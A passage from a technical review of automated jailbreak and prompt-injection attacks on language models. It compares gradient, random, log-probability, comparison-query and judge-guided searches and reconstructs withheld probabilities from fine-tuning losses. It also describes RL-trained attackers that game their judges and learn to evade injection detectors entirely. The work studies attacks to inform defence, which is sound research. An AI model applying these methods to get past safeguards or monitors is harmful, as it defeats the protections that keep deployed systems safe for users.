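The full version of RAILS reached 80%, mainly by choosing better among the strings it had already tried. The basic search returns the string with the lowest loss, but the target may still refuse after a promising start to its answer. The full version records every string it tests and picks 100, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. A classifier then reads the target's complete answers to these strings and filters out the failures. The success rate was still 78% when RAILS had only one try in the final test.

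The classifier is a judge, and this result is better evidence for the value of a judge than TAP's lead over GCG, because the target and the method of proposing strings stay the same. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between the loss and real harm matters more than access to gradients. But they didn't give GCG the same final selection, and GCG might have gained just as much from it.

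### Stronger gradient methods

GCG is an old method, and its failures aren't necessarily caused by its use of gradients. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a flaw in how GCG ranks token swaps. GCG multiplies how well a swap lines up with the gradient by how far it moves the input, so a big move in a poor direction can outrank a small move in a good one.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four newer open models, giving each method the same computing limit and ranking them by the lowest loss they reached. GCG, which uses gradients, had an average rank of about 4.5. RAL, which uses random numbers in place of a gradient, averaged about 5, which is statistically a tie. RAL is a modified copy of PAL, a gradient method that averaged about 3, significantly better than either. PAL's result suggests that gradients can help, even though GCG did not significantly outperform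 RAL. But RAL also tested fewer candidates per round than PAL, 32 instead of 128, so the gradient may not explain all of PAL's advantage over RAL.

Gradients matter much more when the attacker wants the target to output something arbitrary. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well more than 30 methods could force models to produce ten random tokens. With equal computing, the average loss was 4.43 for GCG and 13.01 for RAILS, where lower is better. RAILS probably matches GCG on jailbreaks because many different inputs can get a model to produce a sentence of agreement, which it might well say anyway, so a random search has a fair chance of finding one. Hardly any inputs lead to ten particular random tokens, which is probably why RAILS falls so far behind here.

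Panfilov and colleagues then had AI coding agents design better gradient methods by recombining and tuning existing ones. The best method reduced the average loss to 1.85. It also worked on a model that wasn't used to develop it, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The attack made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% even after careful tuning. Getting a model to print one word is easier than getting an agent to carry out a bank transfer. Nobody has yet run these new methods on Hofer and colleagues' 80 tasks, which would test gradients more fairly than running plain GCG.

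Attackers can also use the gradient of a score other than the probability of a sentence. Pandya and colleagues used a measure of attention, the internal numbers that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. Their attack searches for filler that shifts the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from the rest of the input. Ordinary GCG had almost never beaten SecAlign, a defence that trains models to prefer their users' instructions. The new attack succeeded 75% of the time on a Mistral model with this defence and 57% on a Llama 3 model, with slightly more filler than earlier tests had allowed. An attacker who saw only the text of the replies couldn't have calculated this score, so in this case privileged access revealed weaknesses that the usual loss had missed.

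A search can also combine a judge with gradients. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the target writes several possible answers, a judge picks the most harmful and relevant one, and a gradient search makes that answer more likely. The process then repeats with new answers. The attack succeeded every time on four open models, where the strongest earlier gradient attacks averaged 53.2%. The same kind of judge guided the attack and graded the results, so the 100% is probably too high. Still, it makes sense to have a judge choose which answer the gradient search aims for.

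### Gibberish and persuasion

GCG and TAP also find different kinds of attack. GCG's injections place a plain instruction among near-random tokens, while TAP's are readable. The ones that worked on Qwen3-4B mostly posed as orders from someone in authority. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders or ask the user for more details before acting. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like the normal contents of a document or presented the attacker's action as something the user's task required.

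For a developer, this difference may matter more than the success rates. Nurlanov and colleagues tested jailbreaks against a filter that blocks improbable text, set strictly enough that it also blocked 5% of real users' prompts. Against this filter, GCG succeeded on Llama 2 only 14% of the time, and RAILS 38%. An injection that reads like an invoice would probably get past both that filter and one that detects commanding language, but a developer who tested only with GCG wouldn't find it.

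Good wording can also achieve much of what people credit to optimisation. Ben-Tov and Sharif took strings that a gradient search had optimised for Gemma-3-12B and placed them in a hand-written jailbreak template. Each string then scored above 60% on harmful requests it hadn't been optimised for, mostly because of the template.

Hofer and colleagues left the travel setting out of the search to test whether universal attacks carry over to new tasks. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections worked nearly as well in the travel setting as on familiar tasks, while GCG's lost more of their effect. On GPT-5, TAP's injections still worked on new combinations of tasks within the familiar settings but never worked in the travel setting. Perhaps a claim of authority works in any setting if the model is susceptible to it, while an injection disguised as ordinary content has to fit the setting.

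They tested transfer between models only for GCG. They selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and replayed them on seven other models. On Qwen3-4B, these attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time in the single-task version and 47.5% in the universal one. Success rates fell to between 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models, and to below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for universal attacks.

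All of those attacks came from a single small model, which may be why they transferred so poorly. Nurlanov and colleagues got much better transfer by using RAILS to search on three open models at once. This is hard to do with gradients, because models divide text into different tokens and a gradient for one model's tokens doesn't apply to another's. RAILS only needs to measure the loss, so each model can use its own tokens for the same text. Its jailbreaks worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo, with up to 20 tries per request. Those targets were already old when the paper appeared, and jailbreaks may transfer differently from injections. Hofer and colleagues didn't replay TAP's injections on other models, so their results don't show whether readable, persuasive text transfers better than gibberish.

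## Experiments with token probabilities and their substitutes

In the GCG experiments, random swaps did about as well as gradient-guided ones because the search could still measure how likely a compliant reply was after each swap. An outsider can measure this on a closed model only if the provider returns log-probabilities, which providers have been withdrawing. Researchers have since obtained much of the same information from other features of the same services.

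### Climbing out of a flat refusal

Suppose the cookery chatbot has about six chances in a million of opening its reply with "Here", a log-probability of −12. Someone who reads only the replies would need about 160,000 tries, on average, to see anything but a refusal. An attacker who can read the log-probability adds filler text to the request, changes a few of the filler's tokens at random, and keeps the change if the log-probability goes up. Each gain of 0.5 multiplies the chance of "Here" by about 1.65.

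| Gains of 0.5 so far | Log-probability of "Here" | Chance of "Here" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | −9.5 | 0.0075% |
| 10 | −7 | 0.09% |
| 15 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 20 | −2 | 13.5% |
| 23 | −0.5 | 61% |

The search would keep the same candidates if the service returned only "higher" or "lower" instead of a number, so a substitute needs only to rank two candidates.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025, first posted in 2024) ran this kind of search on 50 harmful requests in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They put each request into a hand-written template and let the program alter only the filler. The average log-probability of the compliant opening word started as low as about −15 and rose towards zero over as many as 10,000 steps. On Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked, and adding the search raised the success rate to about half.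 The rate reached 100% when they started the search on hard requests with filler that had worked on easier ones. They identified the easier requests by their higher log-probabilities. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone succeeded 28% of the time and the full method 96%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used log-probabilities to write the template as well as to run the search. They adjusted its rules one at a time and checked how the log-probability changed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting template worked on every request to that model without any search. It failed completely on GPT-4o, so they used log-probabilities to write another, which succeeded 72% of the time before the search program changed anything. The "template only" results therefore already include some of the benefit of the feedback. The original template also accounted for most of the success Ben-Tov and Sharif had on Gemma-3-12B,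 where it scored 72% with meaningless filler, compared with 2% for the filler alone.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, took on the harder goal of making a model output an exact harmful sentence. Their program uses a surrogate model to shortlist changes, then measures the shortlist on the real target. In a comparison that isolates the value of the last step, filler optimised entirely on Vicuna-13B, an open model, never worked on the smaller Vicuna-7B. When the program used Vicuna-13B only to draw up the shortlist and chose from it using Vicuna-7B's log-probabilities, the success rate was 38.8%.

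Against a version of GPT-3.5, the method produced 79.6% of the sentences for no more than ten cents each. Much of this success again depended on the starting text, which produced 28% of the sentences before any search. When the researchers began from random text instead, they succeeded on only two of 20 sentences.

They also attacked OpenAI's moderation service, a filter that returned a score for each category of harm, and used these scores in place of log-probabilities. After 2,000 requests, they had a piece of text that, when appended, got 99.2% of unseen harmful passages past the filter, although about a third of the passages would have passed without it.

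### What providers return

OpenAI's attempts to restrict log-probabilities show how hard it is to withhold them. Around September 2023 the company stopped reporting them for text that the customer supplies, which had been the simplest way for an attacker to measure how likely the model was to give a wanted reply. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed them from two features that remained, the list of most likely tokens and a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. In March 2024 OpenAI changed how those features interact, which defeated this method, but a slower one still worked as of May.

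*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on recovering hidden prompts, uses that slower method. An attacker finds how much a token must be boosted before the model outputs it, then uses that amount to work out how likely the token was without the boost. Each yes-or-no query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

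Anthropic doesn't return log-probabilities. OpenAI has withheld them for reasoning models since o1-preview, according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on its forum. In January 2026, a customer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models return them when reasoning is switched off, unless the customer also forces the reply into a fixed format. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* records that another customer got them for the top 20 tokens at each position from the older GPT-4.1 nano. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a suitable prompt usually brings the word an attacker wants into the list, so a limit of 20 is not much of an obstacle.

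Google is just as inconsistent about providing log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a customer posted the error message they received when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Google's enterprise platform has offered them for some Gemini models. A few smaller companies, including Cohere, have returned a value for every token in the vocabulary.

### Asking the target to compare

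In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the log-probability with a question to the target. Their program shows the target two versions of an attack that differ by a few random tokens and asks which is more likely to get a certain response. If the target picks the new version, the search continues from it. The attacker sees only text and needs no second model to guide the search.

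For jailbreaks, they used the same 50 requests and the same templates as Andriushchenko and colleagues, with a limit of 200 queries. For prompt injections, they built 56 cases from AgentDojo and counted an attack as successful only if the target called the harmful function.

| Test | Target | Before any search | Guided by log-probabilities | Guided by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
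| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Unavailable | 100% |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Unavailable | 40% |
| Injection | Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Injection | GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Injection | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
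| Injection | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Unavailable | 55.4% |
| Injection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Unavailable | 62.5% |

On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the results of the two kinds of injection search differ by one case out of 56. The Claude results matter more to a developer because they show that a search made progress against models whose provider withheld token probabilities.

The method fails if the target won't answer the question. GPT-4o mini readily compared injections but refused to compare jailbreaks, so the jailbreak search got no signal from it. As defences, Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such comparisons and watching for long runs of nearly identical queries.

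They conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. This is true of the Qwen models in their image tests, where the smallest model always picked the first of two images, even after the researchers swapped the order. The jailbreak results fit less well, since a model can be good at comparing and still be hard to jailbreak. The attack failed on 60% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 and took 79 queries on average, while against its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, it succeeded every time after about 12.

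### Why a comparison works when a rating doesn't

Asking the target for a score from 1 to 100 would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues tried this on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where they could check its answers against its internal numbers. They altered a photograph of a dog step by step until the model was less sure what it showed, and at each step asked how confident it was that the image contained a dog. It answered 0, 5 or 95 almost every time.

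Ratings that coarse hide the small gains a search depends on. If a change lowers the model's real confidence from 97% to 94%, the rating may be 95 both times. Showing the model both images side by side and asking which looks less like a dog tests for the difference directly. The model's comparisons were right on average, and when it wrongly preferred the new image, the two images were nearly equal.

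The search can tolerate a fair number of mistakes, but rejecting a good change does less harm than accepting a bad one. Suppose ten of every 100 random changes help, and each of the others hurts as much as a good one helps. If the target approves 60% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones, the search accepts six good changes and an average of 4.5 bad ones, so it still makes progress. If the target approves 10% of the bad changes, the search accepts nine of them and its results get worse. Qwen's false approvals were mostly of changes that made little difference, so they did less damage than this example assumes.

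Log-probabilities were usually a better signal than comparisons when Zhang and colleagues altered images to make models misidentify what was in them. Attacks using log-probabilities succeeded more often on five of the six models where they tried both, including GPT-4o mini (87.7% against 50.8%) and the smallest Qwen (93.0% against 5.3%). Comparisons did better on Llama-3.2-90B (28.1% against 10.5%). These results probably differ from those for jailbreaks partly because success in the image test meant changing the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, which the log-probability measured directly. In a jailbreak, the log-probability of a compliant opening word is only a proxy for a harmful answer.

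### The odd result on GPT-4.1 mini

The gap on GPT-4.1 mini is 21 requests out of 50, which is too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that pushing the model towards an agreeable opening may trigger its defences, while a question about two prompts looks harmless. That could explain why the model answers the question, but not why the resulting attack works better, because the attacker still has to send the final attack without the question around it.

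For GPT models, the experiment changed the search's goal along with the signal, and the difference in goals may explain more of the result. The comparison search tried to make a refusal less likely, while the log-probability search tried to make a particular agreeable word more likely. A model can begin agreeably and then decline, so a search can more easily meet the second goal without getting a harmful answer.

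Ben-Tov and Sharif have evidence that the choice of goal matters. On Gemma-3-12B, they replaced the stock agreeable opening with the words used by a copy of the model that had been altered to stop refusing. The resulting filler worked more than one and a half times as well on new requests. The stock opening still has some value as a guide. Across the 14 search methods they compared, those that made it more likely also tended to produce more jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

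Perhaps the comparisons also helped very little on this model. The template alone worked on 28% of requests, and the comparison search needed only 4.9 queries on average. If each new piece of filler had an independent 28% chance of working, at least one of a dozen random tries would work 98% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since some requests are harder than others, but a search that accepted changes at random might have come close. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with no search and with log-probabilities, but not with random choices.

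Claude Sonnet 4 is the newest target in the jailbreak comparison, and the 2026 studies that use log-probability attacks don't test them on newer closed models. Park and colleagues used Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack against Llama-2, and Ben-Tov and Sharif tested only open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. So it isn't clear how well either kind of search would work against a current commercial system.

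### Losses from a fine-tuning service

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) did run the random control, but with a different substitute for token probabilities. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a private copy on example prompts and desired replies. The substitute is the training loss that the service reports, which is nearly the same measurement as the loss that GCG minimises.

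The researchers submitted candidate injections to Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini as training examples, each with the reply that a hijacked model would give. They requested so little training that the model hardly changed, so the losses the service returned described the original model. Google shuffled the losses and hadn't documented how it calculated them. The researchers worked out the order with about 7–8% of positions wrong. The losses matched log-probabilities almost perfectly for long replies but were noisy for short ones, though even then the candidate with the lowest loss was usually among the best few of ten.

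They tested the method on 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark by Meta. In the control, the program received random numbers instead of the losses.

| Target | Injection as written | Search with random numbers | Search with fine-tuning losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model. Without the control, nearly 40 points might have been attributed to them. The random version did so well partly because it also received feedback. Both versions tested 45 variants of each injection on the real model and kept whichever worked most often according to a judge. Pass/fail feedback on a few dozen random variants therefore produced almost half of the improvement.

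The losses made less difference on a newer model. When Labunets and colleagues replayed the injections from Gemini 1.0 Pro on Gemini 2.0 Flash, those from the guided search succeeded 86.5% of the time and those from the random search 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

The attack was cheap but slow. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and other charges for the whole set of attacks came to less than ten dollars. Each injection required 90 fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

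Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum strength for the training and required the service to process at least four examples together, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. OpenAI had introduced a similar minimum strength around January 2025, for reasons the researchers didn't know. The researchers warn that such limits also inconvenience honest customers, who need detailed losses and gentle training to get good results.

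Withholding log-probabilities slowed this attack but didn't remove the information from the service. Google's ordinary Gemini interface didn't return log-probabilities when the team began, but its fine-tuning interface returned a close substitute for free. To know what an outsider can measure, a developer therefore has to check every feature whose output depends on the model's probabilities, including those intended for training.

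## Experiments on what a judge tells the attacker, and what happens when it errs

An outsider who can't get log-probabilities or any substitute for them can still use a judge, which needs only the target's replies. The judge's feedback can take four forms. Suppose the cookery chatbot answers a request for a curry by listing coriander among the ingredients and then changing the subject.

| Form of feedback | What the attacker might receive | What the search can do with it |
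|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Not a success" | Discard the attempt |
| Number | "3 out of 10" | Rank the attempt against others |
| Written critique | "It names the herb but gives no quantities or steps" | Tell a language model what to change |
| Separate scores | Relevance 3 out of 3, detail 1 out of 3, completeness 1 out of 2 | Work on the weakest point |

Nasr and colleagues guided their search for prompt injections with written feedback and a critic model's score from 1 to 10. They attached both to each past attempt and showed a selection of these attempts to the model writing the next one. They decided against using a verdict alone because it gives no measure of progress and makes the search nearly random, but they didn't measure how much worse it would have done. Few experiments have changed only the form of feedback.

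### Rankings and critiques

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers need more detailed feedback than a verdict. In its method, an attacker model writes 16 jailbreak prompts from a set of instructions. The program measures the target's loss on each prompt, which is lower when the target is more likely to open with an agreeable sentence. A feedback model then reads a sample of the prompts in order of loss and explains in writing why the lower-loss prompts did better, and a third model uses that explanation to revise the instructions. The attacker works from a written critique, but the ranking used to write it comes from the target's own probabilities.

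They ran 15 rounds on each of 50 harmful requests, using 240 prompts and another 1,920 loss measurements per request. They compared the results with those of PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after reading the target's reply and a judge's assessment, and with those of TAP-T, a version of TAP. Mixtral wrote the prompts for all three methods.

| Target | PAIR | TAP-T | Loss-guided method |
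|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-v2-RR | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The last three targets are models that researchers had trained to resist attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the gap was much larger with a weaker attacker model, Vicuna-13B. It succeeded 64% of the time with the loss-guided method and at most 20% with each of the other two.

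PAIR also seemed to benefit little from extra rounds. It normally stops after three, and when Sabbaghi and colleagues let it run for 15 against Llama-2-7B, it found only two more jailbreaks, or 11% of its total. The loss-guided method found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. But this method also keeps a pool of its best instructions and can go back to an earlier set when the newest ones do badly. PAIR has no such pool, so the difference in feedback may not explain the whole gap.

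A smaller test in the same paper is better controlled. The researchers took ten requests on which the method had succeeded against Llama-3-8B-RR and ran it again, giving the feedback model the prompts in reversed or random order. The feedback model still wrote a critique each time explaining why the "better" prompts were better. The method succeeded on five of the ten requests with the reversed order and on four with the random order. The program still used the true losses to decide which instructions to keep, so the drop seems to come from the misleading critiques, and the true losses may have contributed to the remaining successes. Ten requests is a small sample, and because all ten were past successes, a few might have failed on a second run even with the correct order.

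### Separate scores

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, used a judge called Jev, which assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing text. It answers four questions about each reply: whether the target refused or complied, how relevant the reply is, how specific it is and how complete it is. The program calculates a score

m = P(engaged) × S

where P(engaged) is the probability that the target at least partly complied, and S is the specificity rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If Jev gives an 80% probability that the chatbot engaged with the coriander request, and rates the detail 1 out of 3, then m is about 0.27. The program converts this to 3 out of 10.

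The attacker gets the number, one sentence on the main weakness, and an instruction to keep going or try another strategy. The program chooses that sentence and instruction using the separate scores, which the attacker never sees. The number has the same format as in PAIR, whose attacker normally receives a score from 1 to 10. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe PAIR's feedback as binary, but they were probably comparing the loss with a coarse number.

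With ten queries per request, the Jev-guided attack succeeded 84.4% of the time on average against five open models. TAP succeeded 72.6% of the time, AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuses a library of learned strategies, 59.6%, and PAIR 58.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, the Jev-guided attack succeeded 19% of the time and TAP 15%.

It is hard to credit this lead to the separate scores, because Tan and colleagues never tested the attack without them. The other methods used different judges, and only the new attack had this set of strategies. The new attack also led the best rival by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open models with a limit of just five queries. It runs six lines of attack in parallel, so if they take turns, the first five prompts for each request are all written before the attacker has seen any feedback. Much of the advantage probably comes from starting with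 varied strategies and from having a better judge pick which of the five attempts to submit.

More feedback added little on the easy targets. Raising the limit from 10 queries to 40 increased the average on the open models from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, going from 5 queries to 40 raised the rate from 14% to 31%, although some of that gain must come from having more attempts.

Tan and colleagues did vary the attacker model and the score at which the search stops. Replacing Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B made the Jev-guided attack 8 points worse on one target and TAP 44 points worse. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the same two attacker models, so specific guidance may help most when the model writing the attacks is weak.

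Varying the stopping score shows how far Jev's scores can be trusted. When Tan and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, the success rate according to a separate judge rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, and the average number of queries rose from 6.7 to 13. Raising it again to 0.9 took an average of 22.3 queries and further improved the scores from Jev, but brought no more successes according to the separate judge.

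### Judges as rewards for training

The attacker models described so far stay fixed during the search. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker as it goes, but training stalls if every attempt fails. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompt injections against two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every attempt earned 0, and after training the attacker still succeeded 0% of the time.

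One remedy keeps the pass/fail signal but starts the attacker on easier targets. After Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on less resistant models first, it succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. But when the first model was too weak, the attacker learned tricks that almost never worked on Luna, and training stalled again.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, on an easy target and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for beating only one. An attacker trained on the easy target alone never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded 98% of the time. A program checked whether the target had called the right tool with the right details, so this experiment didn't use a judge either.

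Another remedy is to have a judge compare failed attempts. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small attacker model, AutoInject, with up to 260 attempts per task. After each attempt, a judge estimated the probability that the new injection was better than the best one so far. The program added this probability to the reward, so two failed attempts could earn different rewards.

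This judge is given the two injections and the task but not the target's reply, so its comparison is a prediction based on patterns it has learned about persuasive text and adds no new information about the target. The judge still helped on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the researchers tested the attack without the judge, without the training, and without both.

| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
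|---|---|---|
| Training and judge | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training without the judge | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Judge without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

AgentDojo's ground-truth check counted the successes, so the attacker couldn't raise these figures by fooling the judge. The judge raised the success rate by less than three percentage points on the easy target and by almost 12 on the hard one, or about 17 of the 144 banking tasks. This fits the theory that a richer signal helps more when success is rare.

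The judge made little difference without training. The version with the judge but no training did two points better than the version with neither on GPT-5-nano and two points worse on GPT-4.1-nano. Each difference is about three tasks and could be chance. A judge's comparisons seem to help an attacker much more when it can learn from hundreds of them. All four versions also received the result of the ground-truth check and a signal for whether the agent had completed the user's own task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would rarely see that signal.

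### How attackers game a judge

Training makes an attacker good at whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developer wanted. When Wen and colleagues gave RL-Hammer a small extra reward for correctly formatted output, it learned the format quickly at the expense of the attack.

RL-Hammer also tended to settle on a single trick, and once trained, it wraps nearly the same sentences around every goal. A developer who runs it once may therefore find the same weakness repeatedly. Separate training runs did find different tricks.

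Wen and colleagues then tried to get variety from a single attacker by rewarding it for text that differed from its other attempts. They measured similarity in four ways, and lower scores meant more variety.

| Extra reward for variety | Similarity by word overlap | Similarity according to a model judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.63 | 100% |
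| Different meaning, measured by a text-embedding model | 0.26 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity according to the model judge | 0.32 | 0.00 | 98% |

When the researchers read the attackers' output, they found that these scores reflected superficial changes to the old attack rather than many new attacks. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap had changed capital letters and swapped words. The one rewarded for different meanings had put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection.

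The model judge partly caught the first trick, with a score of 0.63. It missed the second trick entirely, although nobody had trained that attacker to fool it. A weakness that an attacker learns to exploit in one judge can therefore also exist in another.

A model judge used to detect prompt injections caught 85% of RL-Hammer's ordinary attacks. When Wen and colleagues added a training reward for evading this judge, it caught none, and the attacks still worked 97% of the time. Two other detectors, which were not used in the training, went from catching 16% and 17% of the attacks to catching none.

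This behavior can also occur when the score doesn't come from a judge. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence that separates instructions from data, and rewarded it for making a chosen string more likely in the target's output. They also let the attacker choose the string, and it learned to repeat the string many times because language models tend to continue a repetition. The resulting high score gave no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to make the score match real success as closely as possible and to look at what the attacks are doing.

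### A judge that approved nearly everything

Hofer and colleagues measured how often the judge in their TAP experiments was wrong by comparing its verdicts with AgentDojo's ground-truth checks. They reported recall (the share of real successes that the judge approved), precision (the share of its approvals that were real successes) and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right).

From these three figures we can calculate f, the share of attacks that the judge approved, and s, the share that really succeeded. On Qwen3-4B, recall was 100%, so the judge approved every real success and all its errors were false approvals. An accuracy of 53.1% therefore gives f − s = 0.469, and a precision of 52.3% gives s = 0.523f. The solution is f ≈ 0.98 and s ≈ 0.51.

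| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published: recall | 100% | 100% |
| Published: precision | 52.3% | 29.4% |
| Published: accuracy | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| Calculated: share of attacks the judge approved | 98% | 20% |
| Calculated: share that really succeeded | 51% | 6% |
| Calculated: share of failed attacks the judge approved | 97% | 15% |
| Calculated: information in each verdict | 0.02 bits | 0.15 bits |

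On Qwen3-4B, the judge approved about 98% of the attacks when only about half had worked, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which ones had. Its verdicts were more informative on GPT-5, but its accuracy of 85.9% was still lower than the 94% or so that a judge would get by rejecting every attack, since only about 6% of them worked.

These verdicts on finished attacks don't measure how useful the judge's scores were during the search. TAP stops when an injection scores well enough, so the finished attacks on an easy target are mostly ones the judge has already scored highly. The same judge may have been good at telling a hopeless early draft from a promising one, which is what matters during a search. It also assessed less than the ground-truth check did, because it rated only the agent's first response. If an agent agreed to send an email but then got the address wrong, the attack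 would earn a high score and fail the check.

A judge's precision also depends on the target, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge approves every successful attack and 15% of failed ones. When half of all attacks work, 87% of its approvals are right. That falls to 30% when 6% of attacks work, and to 6% when 1% work. A judge that seems reliable on a model that is easy to attack can therefore be wrong in most of its approvals on one that is hard to attack.

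### Why another judge should count the successes

A search makes this worse because it keeps the attempts that the judge scores highest. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts at a task that the target never gets wrong, and the judge approves each failed attempt with a random 15% chance. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. If the attacker reports its best attempt and the same judge decides whether it worked, the target will appear to fail on nearly every task.

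Scores have the same problem. Suppose that the quality of attempts and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest score among 100 attempts will typically be about 3.5 of those standard deviations above average, and half of that lead will be the judge's error. In practice the error can be larger, because a judge's mistakes aren't random. Once a search finds a style of reply that the judge overrates, it produces more replies in that style.

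A fresh judge removes much of this error if it makes different mistakes. In the GPT-5 example, 29% of the attacks the first judge approved were real. Requiring approval from a second judge, equally good and with independent errors, would raise that share to about 73%. If the second judge made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 29%, and the results from RL-Hammer suggest that models' mistakes overlap quite a lot. A ground-truth check avoids this problem.

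Jailbreaks rarely allow such a check, and a reply can sound compliant without being useful. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which automated judges counted such replies as successes, which made attacks look more effective than they were. To avoid this, their formula gives a score of zero to any reply that complies but has no specific content.

Two judges that had no part in the search scored the attacks. The HarmBench classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict, and StrongREJECT rates from 0 to 1 how far a reply fulfils the harmful request. Both ranked the Jev-guided attack first, but they disagreed about the other methods. On GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judged TAP successful on 67% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 44%, but StrongREJECT gave AutoDAN-Turbo the higher average rating, 0.67 to 0.63. On Claude Haiku 5.5, TAP beat PAIR by 15% to 2% according to HarmBench but narrowly lost to it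 according to StrongREJECT. A verdict and an average rating measure different things, so neither judge has to be wrong, but a ranking of attacks can depend on which judge a researcher picks.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also used the HarmBench classifier and found that it sometimes counted harmless answers as jailbreaks. They had three experts read every reply it labeled a jailbreak, without telling them which method had produced it, and counted a jailbreak only if all three agreed. This removes false positives but can't recover real successes the classifier missed, because the experts never saw the replies it had rejected.

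## Benchmarks that give attackers no feedback, some feedback or almost everything

The experiments so far varied an attacker's feedback to measure how much it helped. A benchmark has to fix the feedback in advance, because every model or defence should face the same test. Of three recent evaluations, one lets the attacker learn nothing from the target, one lets it read the target's earlier replies, and one gives it almost anything that might help.

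### A fixed set of single prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes shared tests for AI systems. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. The researchers gave each model every request as written, for a baseline, and then in versions they had rewritten using known jailbreaks. Every prompt began a new conversation, and no reply affected the next prompt.

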